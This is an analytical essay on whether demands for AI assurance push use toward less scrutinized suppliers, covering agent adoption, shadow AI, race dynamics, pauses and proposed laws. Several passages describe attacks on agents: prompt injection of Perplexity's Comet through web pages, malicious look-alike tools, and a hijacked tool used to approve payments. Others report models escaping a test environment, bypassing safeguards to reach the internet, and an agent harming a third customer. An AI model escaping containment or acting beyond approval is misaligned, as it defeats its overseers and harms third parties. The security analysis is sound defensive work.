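Whether deployment appears to have slowed therefore depends on whether a survey counts agents or measures their autonomy. Suppose a company has 10 agents that each complete 100 tasks a day, half of them without human approval. A year later it has 40 agents, but each may complete only 10 of its 100 daily tasks without approval. The number of agents has quadrupled, while the tasks they complete without approval have fallen from 500 a day to 400.

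Some companies also seem to be delaying investment. ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?* cites a Gartner poll in which 31% of respondents planned to wait for the technology to develop before investing further. Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel 40% of current agent projects by 2027. Not all of those cancellations would be a response to missing evidence, since projects can also fail because of high costs or poor results.

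### Official advice to start with low-risk tasks

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommended similar caution in May 2026. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering simpler options first, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

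One of their scenarios shows why access matters. A company gives an agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts to handle purchasing, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step.

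The agencies mainly recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, and expanding its autonomy in stages. A person should approve actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse, and the organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions these are.

These limits on access reduce the need for evidence about how an agent will behave, because they reduce the harm it can cause even if tests fail to predict its behavior. A company that can't establish how an agent will behave may therefore still use it safely for a narrow task, though it loses some of the benefit because a person has to complete the work.

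The time spent on approval depends on how many requests need it. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and a person takes two minutes to check each one, checking takes about 33 hours a day. If only the riskiest 5% need approval, it takes less than two. Selective approval might therefore hardly slow down an agent that could be pointless if every request needed approval, provided the company can tell in advance which requests are risky.

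The advice isn't binding, and some organisations have already gone further than it recommends. The agencies write that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence, which are not low-risk tasks.

### Employees who use AI without their employer's support

A company can control the agents it buys more easily than the tools its employees find for themselves. The strongest evidence on employees' use of such tools comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). The workers were in 11 occupations well suited to AI chatbots, such as accounting, marketing and software development.

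| Employer's approach | Workers who had used chatbots at work | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | about 40% | about 7% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Many workers therefore use chatbots without any help from their employer, though far more do so with it. Chicago Booth reports that an earlier round of the research also suggested that employers' policies were holding workers back. Only 10% of workers cited fear of being replaced by AI.

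The Danish figures allow a rough guess at leakage if we assume that all chatbot use at the most supportive workplaces goes through the company's own system, and that employer support causes the whole difference between the two groups. If those employers withdrew their support, approved use would fall by 93 workers in every 100, and 40 of those 100 would use chatbots on their own. The leakage rate would then be about 0.43 (40/93), or 0.25 for daily use.

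Both assumptions could be wrong. Some workers with a company chatbot probably use private accounts too, which would make the true rate lower. Employers may also have introduced chatbots because their staff were already keen to use them, and keen staff would be more likely to keep using them without support, which would make the true rate higher. The survey compared different workplaces, so it can't show whether the true rate is higher or lower.

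An employer that doesn't support AI use hasn't necessarily banned it. In Pew Research Center's *Workers' experience with AI chatbots in their jobs*, half of workers said their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged chatbots. Employers may simply have made no decision about much of the use labeled unapproved in surveys.

In surveys, many employees admit to breaking their employer's rules on AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. They used free public tools (70%) more than tools from their employer (42%), so at least 12% used both. In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The 44% doesn't measure a move to unapproved tools, because employees could also break policy by entering confidential data into an approved one.

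A survey by PagerDuty, a software company, found that two thirds of respondents had used AI at work that they believed their employer prohibited, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. The figure was 72% at organisations with at least 1,500 people and 60% at smaller ones. This may be because large organisations have more rules, or because their employees are less sure what the rules are.

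All these figures describe chatbots or AI in general and may not hold for agents. A chatbot in a private account, such as some doctors use, mostly receives what a person types or uploads. An agent on a work computer may also be able to open files, send messages and use the employee's other accounts, so each unapproved agent could do more damage than an unapproved chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents software that looks for unapproved agents on company computers. If employers ran it widely and shared the results, researchers could count these agents without relying on employees to admit using them.

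### What happens after a ban

Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In that case, unapproved use led to the ban. A survey that finds more secret use at companies with bans therefore can't show by itself that bans cause secret use.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals that describe how a ban on AI can shift its use to personal devices. Three kept using AI on personal laptops but avoided it on company devices. Several were unwilling to give up the productivity they gained from AI, and one feared that without it they would be slower than colleagues. One who sometimes supervised other employees had "turned a blind eye" to prohibited use that seemed responsible. These workers may have more reason than most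 to ignore a ban, because AI can help them with tasks that inaccessible software makes slow. The interviews show that this shift happens but don't measure how often.

In a study by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, reported in Tech.co's *Study*, 28% of employees who used AI at work said they would continue if their employer prohibited it. If all the AI users surveyed had been using approved tools and did as they said, a ban would have a leakage rate of 0.28. But people may behave differently when a deadline approaches or a colleague is fired for breaking the rule.

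The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Italy, which suddenly banned ChatGPT in 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, but that effect shrank over the following days.

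This could mean that developers got around the ban, switched to other legal tools, or managed well without ChatGPT. A workplace ban is also different because an employer can block a website on its own computers but not on an employee's phone. Measuring leakage would require records of AI use on both private and company devices.

### What agent developers disclose

Companies that look for evidence before buying an agent will find little that is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles information on 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. The information came from websites, documentation and published papers, and developers had four weeks to correct it.

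| Public information found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| At least one security or compliance standard | 25 |
| A company framework for AI safety | 15 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

The most common evidence provides little information about how the agent behaves. Standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover how a company protects data and manages security, so a supplier can meet them and still sell an agent that books the wrong flight.

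Safety tests of the underlying AI model don't fill the gap either. Nearly all 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory, instructions and permissions, which often come from other companies. With HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot builds the agent platform, and the customer configures the agent without being able to inspect the model. HubSpot can't foresee every use. It had outside specialists try to break into the product but didn't publish their methods or results.

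A developer that publishes no test results may still have run tests. Suppliers may show results privately to large customers, and only four developers gave Staufer and colleagues substantive comments. Business platforms lacked 66% of the safety information that the Index looked for, compared with 44% for chat products. Either business customers get more of this information privately, or many buy without it.

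Disclosure doesn't make an agent safe either. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, yet it was among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Researchers probably examine popular agents more closely, so a less scrutinized product could have a clean record because nobody has looked for its faults.

### Add-ons from other suppliers

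A company that has vetted an agent may still connect it to tools from developers it doesn't know. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. A tool connected this way can also send instructions back to the agent.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, attackers can publish a harmful tool with a name that is the same as or similar to a legitimate tool's. Agents may also choose tools by reading their descriptions, and they more often pick those with persuasive wording. A dishonest supplier could therefore attract agents without deceiving any human buyer.

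Some tools download new code while they run, so a marketplace that checked each tool only at first listing would miss later changes. Like a certificate, such a check can go out of date, and the problem grows with every tool a company adds. The agencies recommend that organisations keep a list of approved tools and versions and verify them regularly. Employees who find the list too short have a reason to connect other tools on their own.

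An agent can receive harmful instructions even without a bad add-on. In 2025, security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could act as a command to Comet, an agent built into the web browser of the AI company Perplexity. Other attacks used web addresses to extract data from services connected to Comet. Staufer and colleagues found no outside testing and no published safety evaluation of Comet, so customers had no public results that might have warned them.

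### What buyers can check, and what appears only in use

Much of an agent's design is open to inspection before purchase. Its behaviour is harder to establish:

| Before purchase | Only in use |
|---|---|
| Which data and systems it needs to access | Whether staff gradually give it more access |
| Whether a person can stop it and which actions need approval | Whether people notice a bad action in time |
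| Where its add-ons come from | What changes after an add-on is updated |
| How it handles the buyer's own test cases | How it handles situations nobody thought to test |
| Whether it keeps detailed logs | How it interacts with other agents over time |

Even the simplest items on the left can rule out a product. Staufer and colleagues found four autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them.

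Test cases reveal less because they have the same weaknesses as benchmarks for AI models. The agencies add that an agent may respond differently when given the same request twice.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete a task for its user. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. An ordinary test could easily miss this failure, because the agent would have passed any test that checked only whether it completed the task.

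Many businesses have had AI features fail after passing tests. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment reported that an agent or other language model feature had passed and then caused a problem for customers within the previous 12 months. In June, the figure was 50% of all respondents, or about 54% excluding those whose organisations ran no tests.

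These are shares of companies, not agents, so they don't mean that most agents fail. If a company deploys 50 agents and each has a 2% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 64%. A company with many fairly reliable agents could easily be among the 61%.

Monitoring could catch some of what tests miss, but most companies don't monitor whether an agent's answers are right. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% monitored only whether an agent was running properly, including its speed, cost and errors, while 23% automatically checked its answers. Monitoring only how an agent runs would not flag one that sent a customer the wrong refund.

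### Do buyers pay more for certified agents?

Companies are spending on assurance, but much of the money seems to go to their own checks. When VentureBeat asked in August which type of spending on agent reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review and 26% chose tools for monitoring agents in use. Only 11% expected no increase. In the June survey, 28% of respondents said cost mattered most when choosing a supplier of testing tools, 27% said ease of integration and 24% said accuracy. With 157 respondents, these shares are practically equal, so accuracy had no clear advantage over cost.

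None of these figures include agents' prices, so they can't show whether a certificate lets a developer charge more. The Index offers only indirect evidence. Developers of 25 agents document a security or compliance standard, but only five disclose results from their own safety tests. This suggests that developers expect customers to care about the standards or insist on them.

Meeting an entry requirement can increase a supplier's sales without raising its price. If large customers refuse to buy from anyone without SOC 2, a data security certificate, every serious supplier will get it and none can charge extra for it. Buyers then can't use it to choose among those suppliers, and it doesn't measure which agent makes fewer mistakes. A certificate based on the agent's own failure rate could help them compare agents, but only if its tests predicted failures better than the tests companies run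 now.

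## Does caution by one developer or country hand ground to others?

A company that delays buying an AI agent mostly affects its own business, but a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) has rivals building much the same thing. If it waits for evidence that a model is safe and a less careful rival doesn't, the rival may gain its customers, its best researchers and its influence over how the industry behaves. The world would then get the same capabilities at about the same time from a less careful developer, which would be a leakage rate close to 1.

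### The race argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that each AI developer has a reason to speed up, even though most might prefer a slower and safer race. Responsible development costs money for testing and research, and a company must be willing to delay a system or give it up. Delay is especially harmful to a company when being first is an advantage. The first company can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they may not pay extra for safety.

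Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, turn the problem into a game. Two developers race for a prize. One that ignores safety works s times as fast as one that doesn't, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. With s = 1.5 and a 50% chance of disaster, a developer's average payoff per round is roughly as follows, on a scale where two safe developers share 100:

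| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

Each developer does better by working unsafely whatever the rival does, but if both work unsafely, each gets 37.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both worked safely. In general, both would be better off working safely once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But developers who copy whatever has worked for others drift toward unsafe work unless that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% here. Below 33%, taking the risk is best for both developers, but the model includes only their own losses. If a disaster also hurt the public, safe work would be best for society at lower probabilities too.

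In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers."

A careful company may also need a lead over its competitors to do any good. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that companies can take costly precautions, such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks risky, only if they are ahead and have some market power. Decker also argues that if the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

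### What is a lead worth?

In the game, the fastest developer wins a large prize. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong for AI. Companies that enter a market later can build on the leader's research and know more about customers and regulation, and some studies find that they often do better. The race may also have no finish line, in which case a company that delays loses its position for a while rather than the whole prize. Askell and colleagues say they analyze the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

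The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries gain very little by giving up safety oversight to win the AI race, a policy Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that permanently gives up oversight gets only a brief lead.

That evidence weakens the case for speed, but a company that pauses for a few months can still lose first place if its rivals are only a few months behind. The loss matters less if customers switch whenever a better model appears, because the company can win them back. It may not be able to if they have built their businesses around a rival's model.

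Abiri also argues that oversight is less of a burden than its critics claim, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and investment flows toward regulated markets. The article cites a review of environmental regulation that found its effects on competitiveness were generally small. Evidence from medical devices is less favorable to this argument, since submissions of new devices roughly quadrupled when the FDA moved device types to an easier regulatory route. A duty to assess and disclose risks may be a small burden for a frontier developer, but a requirement for strong evidence before each release could be a large one.

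Moving fast can itself cause delays. Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier developer that avoids such setbacks might finish no later. Parrack also thinks America's main advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its lead of a few months in research. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore give up some of its lead and regain it later, unless export controls on chips fail or China pools its computing power while American companies can't.

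The followers' speed also depends partly on the leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced methods to steal and weaker American models to learn from through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. If followers depended heavily on distillation, caution by the leaders would reduce less scrutinized development too, and the leakage rate would be negative. If followers replaced distillation with their own research, the rate could still be high. Neither Parrack nor Lifland and colleagues establish which is more likely.

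### Two developers that slowed down in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but does not quantify it.

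In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and was not responding to an incident. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds 6–12 months.

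The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated a much smaller effect. It uses a computer model of how AI development speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and compares when capabilities arrive with and without a given measure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

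The two claims are compatible. Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop its research, so its staff and their AI tools can keep improving the methods for the January run. A product could then reach customers six weeks late while the company's research falls only days behind.

Two to three days is about 5–7% of a six-week delay, but this isn't a leakage rate because it doesn't measure how many customers moved to a rival or how careful that rival was. The figure seems to be small mainly because research continues inside Anthropic, not because competitors take over its work. If so, the delay gives rivals little ground in research, but it also gives society little extra time. Its main benefit would have to come from what Anthropic does during the six weeks, such as making its model harder to steal.

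Waiting periods have larger effects in the same model. Anthropic also said it would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60–90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI), and Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones:

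| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects add up. They remain modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures assume that developers follow the rule throughout, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer period are highly uncertain.

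Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do Anthropic great harm. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But the shares had fallen the week before, and Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow competitors. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay did Anthropic little harm because it barely changed the company's work.

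### Would rivals follow?

Caution can also spread from one developer to others, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. This is the company's own account and comes without numbers. Rivals also have more reason to copy a practice that attracts staff than a delay that loses them sales.

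Another comment on StanislavKrym's post puts the choice in numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing. But suppose the chance rises to 95% (an invented figure) if everyone slows down. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that rivals follow is above about 57%, because (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) is about 0.57.

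The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a pause that risks much less. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a company announce a pause in capability research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others don't pause too. If a failed attempt lowers the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 78%, the pause is worthwhile even with only a 12% chance that rivals follow. The disagreement is therefore about how much ground a company loses before it resumes and how likely its rivals are to follow.

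The race argument also works only if the company in front really is safer, and a government or customer can't rely on a company's opinion of itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin criticises a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make their models safer, and release them just before less careful companies catch up. He argues that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist plan to win the race, since both sides consider themselves the good guys and conclude that they should accelerate. The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic shows how hard it is to establish which company is safer, since nobody has published comparable test results for the new suppliers.

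### Chinese models as the less scrutinized alternative

Open-weight models are an obvious alternative for customers if closed models become slower to arrive or harder to use. One measure of how far behind they are is the number of days since a closed model first reached an open model's current score. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo was 177 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The gap is larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

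Anthropic's six weeks are a little less than half of Kimi's 93 days. If every closed developer stopped improving its models for three months and Kimi's developer kept its pace, Kimi would roughly catch up. If only Anthropic stopped, most of its customers could get a more capable model from OpenAI or Google and would not need to turn to China. The lag compares scores on capability tests, so it does not measure safety.

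American companies are already adopting Chinese open-weight models. In a 20 November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (described in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs attribute the trend to the models' low prices, easy customisation and good quality. They call it a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work.

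Price alone could explain much of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model in September three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Another open model was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but analysts who sell research on the AI industry reached a similar conclusion. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They report that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. The figures come from different months, so they show that open models are heavily used but not that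 their use has overtaken OpenAI's.

The stated reasons don't include escaping scrutiny, though "easy customisation" could cover it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it on private data for ordinary commercial reasons, but it can also remove refusals, ignore a supplier's terms of use and keep the supplier from seeing what it does. A survey answer wouldn't separate these motives, and few companies would volunteer that they wanted to escape scrutiny.

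Comparing tasks would be more informative. If companies choose Chinese models mainly to save money, adoption should be highest where they process the most text. If they want to avoid restrictions, adoption should be highest for work that closed models often refuse, such as some security research, even where the volume is small. Until someone makes that comparison, price and quality are the better-supported explanation, and the growth of Chinese models can't count as leakage from demands for assurance. Whatever their reason for switching, the companies that use these models are less scrutinized than before in one respect, because the original developer no longer monitors for misuse.

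### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model it is holding back from customers, weakens the race argument in one way. A company that delays a release to gather evidence loses sales, but it can keep using the model to write code and design the next one, so it need not fall behind in research. The evidence then protects customers, but outsiders can't see how the company uses its most capable model.

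*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why developers' internal use of AI systems may be riskier than public use. Developers often give employees "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. But its users are known employees rather than anonymous customers, so the company has more control over them.

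Three laws reach internal use, though none reaches it fully. The table summarises their analysis, which describes the laws as they stood in January 2026:

| Law | What it asks of internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Probably covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use"; developers must report serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
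| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | The law doesn't define "extensive" internal use, and it has no register of developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register | The same undefined term; no protection for whistleblowers |

A federal bill proposed in 2025 would enforce its ban only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

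Even a company that complies can leave regulators with outdated information. It might assess a system in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company decides whether any single change was large enough to disclose. The next quarterly report contains a summary without the test data, and regulators cannot independently check it.

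Users complain about a product on sale, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but a model used only inside the company gets none of this attention. So nobody can say how often developers respond to demands for assurance by keeping a model in-house for longer. A count of public releases would show such a model as delayed when it is already in daily use. Anthropic's 14-day wait is unusual because it directly restricts internal use, though only for research that improves capabilities.

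### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Countries can also act alone. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, while neighbouring countries kept access. The order concerned privacy rather than the model's reliability.

To measure the ban's effect, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, which removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries alike, such as a holiday. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

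The researchers used data on Google searches and Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to test whether people got around the ban. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match Italy's earlier figures. Use of tools for bypassing blocks rose significantly. They concluded that people quickly found ways around the restriction but lost working time doing so.

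Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, gives reason to doubt the 50% figure. It found no general fall in experienced developers' output, and its larger sample, with daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, makes this result more credible than the earlier one. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, perhaps because they had relied on ChatGPT for tasks it did badly.

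The evidence of circumvention doesn't depend on either productivity estimate, but it isn't enough to calculate a leakage rate. People use Tor for many purposes, and neither Tor traffic nor Google searches show how many people went on to use ChatGPT. Those who did moved to a less scrutinized channel without changing supplier, since they reached the same chatbot by faking their location. Such a ban is far easier to evade than a rule about software built into a hospital's scanners, for example, because people can get around it with a program that takes a minute to install.

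### Late launches in the European Union

Companies sometimes keep a product out of a market themselves. Several well-known AI products reached the EU months after the United States:

| Product | United States | EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | about 4 months |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | about 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | end of March 2025 | about 5 months |

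The European laws that contributed to these delays concerned privacy and competition, not evidence that AI was safe. The Irish data protection authority said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it enough information about Bard's effects on privacy. A year later, Meta postponed its assistant after the same authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after all three launches.

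The competition law covered Apple's iPhone software but not its Mac software, and European Mac users could use Apple Intelligence, in American English, from October 2024. Translation and weak demand therefore can't explain the whole wait on iPhones. The law, or Apple's reaction to it, probably does. Apple opposed the law and had an interest in making its drawbacks visible, so the five-month wait may have been longer than compliance required.

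These prominent examples aren't a representative sample, because products that launch everywhere on the same day rarely make news. They therefore can't show how late the average AI product arrives in Europe. The delays also didn't necessarily send Europeans to less scrutinized suppliers. Google lost ground to OpenAI for a few months, but someone in France who couldn't use Bard in May 2023 could use ChatGPT, which fell under the same data protection law.

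## What lets scrutiny rise without business moving elsewhere?

A supplier has reason to move business beyond a rule's reach when it can earn more there. Remedies for this leakage can make business outside the rule less profitable, or make compliance cheaper or more rewarding. Most of the measured evidence on these remedies comes from medical devices and banking, so their effect on AI is partly inferred.

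### One rule for the same use

If a rule covers a use of AI regardless of who supplies it, changing supplier doesn't avoid the rule. For example, if every mortgage lender had to validate its credit models, a borrower who left a bank for a shadow bank would still be assessed with a validated model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hold banks and shadow banks to the same standards, and the loans they buy from both default at similar rates, which partly supports this argument.

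Such a rule works only if someone enforces it. Medical device law already applied to diagnostic chatbots from any supplier, yet Freyer and colleagues easily found unapproved ones in app stores. The rule also has to cover companies far enough up the supply chain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak safety minimum for the company that adapts an AI model lets the original developer do less on safety. A national rule applies only within the country's borders, and in 2023 Italians could get around one by disguising their location.

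### Whom the bills in Congress would cover

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which has passed, would apply to developers of the most advanced models rather than to particular uses of AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

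| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Condition for release** | No binding federal safety standard | Approval of each advanced model | Government safety standards, tested before internal use too |
| **Notable addition** | Least prescriptive of the three | Would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

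FRONTIER sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending. Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers in the July version, which Trahan has since revised:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report when deploying a new model; report serious incidents |
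| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

A laboratory that spends $3 billion but sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* raised this problem with the June draft, giving Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as an example. Under that draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version narrowed the gap, but a laboratory that releases nothing would still owe little beyond incident reports, because the public report is due on deployment.

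Two details could weaken the boundary over time. The July text of Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money spent on security and evaluation towards the spending thresholds, so a developer just below a threshold could cross it by testing more. The regulator could raise the thresholds but has no stated power to lower them, so if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, more of those models would fall outside the law.

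Companies that only use AI also fall mostly outside these proposals. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) made this point about the June draft, and the July version of FRONTIER leaves rules for deployers and users to the states. Senator Schiff similarly described MONITOR's target as the "most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development" in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. A hospital's chatbot or an office agent would get federal scrutiny only through the underlying model. SAFE's liability rule might reach further, because a model can harm third parties in any of these uses.

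Open-weight models are even harder to cover. FRONTIER's emergency orders could stop a developer from training, deploying or using a model, but they don't reach copies that other people have already downloaded. Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed models by about three months, so if that gap holds, they would pass today's best closed models long before the measures took effect.

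### Liability that small firms can't escape

Heavier liability pushes business towards firms too poor to pay damages, unless those firms must carry insurance or hold a minimum of capital. In the earlier example, a judgment-proof firm with assets of 40 refused to pay 3 for a test that would halve its 10% chance of causing harm of 100. If the firm had to insure against the full 100, a fair premium would be 10 without the test and 5 with it, so the firm would save 5 by spending 3. Under a capital requirement of 80, the test would save the firm 4 and so would also be worth buying, but the firm would have to raise another 40 or leave the market.

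Rogers's finding that the largest device manufacturers increased their safety patents most points the same way, though only weakly.

Insurance encourages firms to test their AI systems only if insurers can tell which firms have done so. Otherwise, insurers charge everyone the same premium and testing saves a firm nothing. In *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, expects insurance to increase demand for assurance eventually, but finds that insurers first need a more developed assurance market. If a government makes insurance compulsory before then, insurers may have to guess what to charge.

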